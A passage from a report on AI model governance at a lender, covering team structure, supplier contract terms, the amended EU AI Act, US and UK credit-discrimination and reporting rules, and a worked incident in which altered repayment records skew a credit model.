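A joint team would have a good chance of connecting the night-time login, the seller's file and the wider gap, because the same people would see all of them. But it would put the people who build a model and the people who criticise it under one manager, who may not want to report a failure. A joint team of four full-time staff would also be expensive, at roughly 6,800 hours of work a year. If the lender instead kept separate teams and called six people together for half an hour after each of its 40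 alarms a year, the meetings would take 120 staff hours.

Separate teams need shared records, described earlier, and a rule that forces them to talk. A team should open a joint case within one working day if:

- its alarm concerns a model version, or data for one, that has produced another signal in the past quarter, even if someone closed that signal as harmless
- a group is being harmed and nobody knows why
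- somebody proposes a safeguard that would break a security or fairness limit.

The rule's mention of closed signals matters because security staff had closed the login alert. Under the rule, the new seller's file would still have brought the teams together before version 14 went live, since both events concerned that version's data.

The Federal Reserve's guidance allows either separate teams or a joint team, because it treats the rigour of a review as more important than how the teams are organised. Separate teams are better for this lender. A company with one model and five technical staff will have to use a joint team, and should pay an outsider to do the independent review.

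### What a supplier contract must provide

The investigation into version 14 stalled partly because the seller held the evidence and the lender had no right to see it. A contract could have given the lender that right.

| Term | What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Inputs, outputs, version numbers and retrieved documents, in a form the lender can export | Without them, staff can't replay a decision |
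| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version still available; same-day notice of urgent security fixes | Staff need time to test both versions on the same cases |
| Test access | Written permission to try hostile inputs on an isolated copy, with enough queries | Standard terms may forbid such tests; the purchasing test alone took 300 runs |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected incident, including one at the supplier's own suppliers; no deletion of evidence | Some legal deadlines are 72 hours or less |
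| Explanations | A way to change one input and rescore; help in answering applicants, regulators and courts | The lender has to give true reasons, whoever built the model |
| Source records (for data sellers) | Payment records for any sample of loans the lender chooses | This would have exposed the false defaults before training |

The European Commission's *Article 13* gives buyers some leverage by setting out what the instructions for a high-risk system must contain, including its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and how users can collect its logs. But it requires performance for particular groups only "when appropriate" and information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable", so the contract should require both unconditionally.

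Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components. The agreement must cover information, technical access and other help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added that breaching this duty can lead to a fine. The duty would not apply to the purchasing assistant, which is not a high-risk system.

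If a large supplier refuses to negotiate, the lender can limit what it uses the product for. Without logs or notice of changes, the lender can still use the product for low-risk tasks such as recommending office chairs, but should not use it to summarise anyone's income.

### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count, including assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act and moved the start for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up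 national authorities.

Most duties fall on either the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, or the deployer, who uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines both roles. A company that builds a model for its own use can be both, as the lender is for its credit model. Being based outside the EU does not exempt the lender, because the Act also applies when a system's output is used in the EU and affects people there.

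The document assistant is harder to classify. When it describes an applicant's income as unstable, it helps assess creditworthiness. If it only copied figures from a bank statement, it might qualify for the Article 6(3) exception for narrow procedural tasks, but systems that profile people cannot use that exception. The lender would have to document its reasoning either way.

| Subject | Article | Who has the duty |
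|---|---|---|
| Data quality and bias | 10 | Provider |
| Information for users of the system | 13 | Provider |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Provider |
| Oversight, monitoring in use and logs | 26 | Deployer |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | 27 | Some deployers, including users of credit scoring |
| Monitoring after release | 72 | Provider |
| Reports of serious incidents | 73 | Provider, with deployers passing on what they find |
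| Explanation of individual decisions | 86 | Deployer |

**Data and bias.** The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to keep track of where their data came from, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. The data must be representative enough for its purpose and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. A lender that never compared its loan table with the payment ledger would struggle to meet this requirement. The article also specifically addresses cases where a model's outputs influence its future inputs, as happens when a credit model learns only from the people it approved.

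Testing for bias usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The amendment widened an exception that had covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a, which already applies, also covers deployers, and providers of other systems and models, where the processing is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, although providers of high-risk systems will have to do so under Article 10.

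The conditions are strict. The lender must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Two of these conditions complicate the monitoring described earlier. An outside reviewer may count as another party, so it is safest to give the reviewer only group totals. A gap can also return after a correction, so the lender needs to justify a retention period long enough for continued monitoring. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

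**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The European Commission's *Article 15* names data poisoning, poisoned components and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, but seems to cover it by requiring resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's outputs. The article also covers errors and faults that occur without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal study, explains that non-adversarial robustness often concerns shifts in data, for example after a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine. For the lender, a closed car dealer and a poisoned loan table therefore both raise questions under Article 15, even before anyone knows which of them widened the gap.

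Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for the lender, whose loans take longer to default. Financial institutions keep these logs under existing financial rules and can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the governance rules that already bind them. *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also requires deployers to assess a credit scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private companies are exempt, but the European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions banks and insurers as examples of those that are not.

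A high-risk system already in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amended Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes in their designs". Orrick describes the test as whether the system is "substantially modified", but the Act defines "substantial modification" separately. Replacing a complicated model with a readable formula would probably be a significant design change, but quarterly retraining with the same inputs and method may not be.

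This gives companies a reason to keep an old, opaque model unchanged, which is the opposite of what the Act is for. The lender would gain little by keeping its old model, because discrimination and data protection law already apply to it. If the lender switches to a simpler model, it should do so because that model is better, and should build it to the new standard from the start.

### Explaining a refusal in the EU

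The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

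EU law often entitles credit applicants to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU AI Act matters more when a loan officer makes the actual decision with a model's help. EU countries were also due to apply a new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026, which lets applicants ask for an explanation and human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them.

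In February 2025, the court described what a good explanation contains, in a case about a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract because of her credit score. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so a complex formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might help. Researchers have used this sort of explanation to copy models, as described earlier, but sending one letter to each real applicant is a small risk compared with running a quote tool that answers thousands of questions. If a supplier claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine the material and decide what the applicant may see.

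### Guidance for US banks

The Federal Reserve issued its revised guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026 with two other federal bank regulators. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how American banks tested their models since 2011. The regulators still recommend validation, monitoring, an inventory of models and independent challenge. They also expect banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code or data.

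The guidance is not binding, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If the lender's average loan were $10,000, it would lend about $690 million a year, which suggests it is far smaller than that. The guidance may still apply to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex.

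The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers models like the lender's credit model, but not the lender's document and purchasing assistants. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything excluded. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, mentions a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

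SR 26-2 is also of limited use here because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and does not discuss discrimination or attacks. A model that wrongly refuses 150 good borrowers in group B loses the bank some interest but harms those borrowers much more. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance. A bank could therefore follow SR 26-2 carefully without ever measuring the gap between groups.

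### US credit discrimination and reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act clearly forbids lenders to treat someone worse because of race, sex, age or several other characteristics. Its application to disparate impact is more contested. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others without sufficient business justification. The weight on neighbourhood in the lender's formula might be such a rule.

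Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give them low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing them from Regulation B, which implements the Act. The lender would still be unwise to stop measuring its gap. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and states have their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that its AI underwriting had harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. A large unexplained gap may also be a sign of intentional discrimination or tampering.

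Measuring the gap is harder in the United States than under Article 4a. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions that include home loans and certain self-tests. Many lenders therefore have to estimate group membership, which introduces the errors described earlier.

The rules on reasons for refusal are more settled. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually used. Neither "other" nor a statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score is specific enough, and one model in Agarwal and colleagues' test often gave "other" as a reason. An unfaithful explanation can therefore break the law even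 if the refusal was correct and the model treats every group alike. The lender doesn't have to publish its model's weights, so the ranked reasons recommended earlier suit these rules well.

### Colorado and the Workday case

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions, including lending and hiring. In August 2025 its legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, to allow time to rewrite the law in the 2026 session. A checklist based on the 2024 text may be wrong about both the duties and the dates, so the lender's lawyers should work from the current statute. A December 2025 executive order criticised the Colorado law and set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal a state law.

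In *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case filed in 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools had rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the argument that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but they show that a supplier can face a discrimination claim directly, which gives it a reason to keep logs and test for bias. An employer that buys such a tool remains responsible for its own hiring.

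### The United Kingdom

The UK relies mainly on existing law. The Equality Act 2010 forbids lenders and employers from discriminating indirectly, even unintentionally, unless they can justify the practice. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on significant decisions made solely by automated means, but companies must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Companies must also report data breaches that put people at risk within 72 hours of discovering them, to the Information Commissioner in the UK and to national regulators in the EU.

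### One event, three sets of duties

Suppose the lender serves EU customers through a bank in Ireland, and the investigation into version 14 had found that an intruder used a stolen password to change the repayment records of 400 past borrowers in group B. The new model then wrongly refused 150 applicants from that group. The alarm sounds at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and staff discover the altered records at 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

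**Security.** The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to report major technology incidents. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it, which here is 3 p.m. on Thursday. This incident may not count as major because it affected so few customers, but somebody has to decide that the same day.

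**Privacy.** The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes unauthorised alteration, so the lender may have to notify the regulator even if nobody copied the records. Any notification is due within 72 hours of discovery, by 3 p.m. on Saturday. If the breach poses a high risk to the 400 past borrowers whose records the intruder changed, the lender must tell them too. The 150 refused applicants are a separate group who need new credit decisions, and the lender could fully meet its duty to notify without providing them.

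**Discrimination.** If group B is an ethnic group, EU law forbids unjustified indirect discrimination against it in services, whatever the intention, and false data are hardly a justification. The AI Act counts an AI malfunction that leads to a breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident as soon as it establishes a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several EU countries. It isn't obvious whether a company becomes aware at the first alarm or only once lawyers conclude that the refusals were unlawful, so counting from Monday's alarm is the cautious choice.

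No report under Article 73 would be due in 2026. The article formally applies, but the European Commission explained in a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) that such duties have no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply. The same is true of the right to an explanation in Article 86. After 2 December 2027, both would affect the lender if the new rules covered its model.

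The cause changes some of these duties and leaves others alone:

| Duty | An intruder changed the records | The seller's software mislabelled them |
|---|---|---|
| Security report | Yes, if the incident is major | Unlikely |
| Data breach notice | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Probably not, but the lender must correct the records |
| AI Act report, for a model under the new rules | Yes, if the refusals were unlawful | The same |
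| New decisions for the 150 applicants | Yes | Yes |

Discrimination duties apply whether or not there was an attack, so a lender that waited to prove one before calling its lawyers could miss them. Banks that already report incidents under equivalent EU rules are partly exempt from Article 73, but the exemption doesn't cover breaches of fundamental rights, so they would still have to report the discrimination.

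The position would be different for American customers. State breach laws mostly cover cases in which someone obtains personal data, so changing records without copying them might not trigger a notice. Federal regulators expect a bank to notify them within 36 hours of determining that an incident has seriously disrupted its services or is reasonably likely to do so, but 150 wrong refusals would probably not cause that much disruption. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still apply to each refusal.

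Article 73 also affects the repair. Before telling the authorities, a provider must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Returning to version 13 should be allowed if the lender has kept an intact copy of version 14, but retraining over that copy would not be. The authority that receives the report must inform the bodies that enforce fundamental rights, and under the amended Article 77 those bodies can request the lender's documents through that authority.

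Legal staff should write every notice from one agreed account of the facts, which the technical teams keep up to date. They do not have to wait for a complete account, because both the GDPR and Article 73 of the EU AI Act allow a company to send what it knows by the deadline and the rest later.
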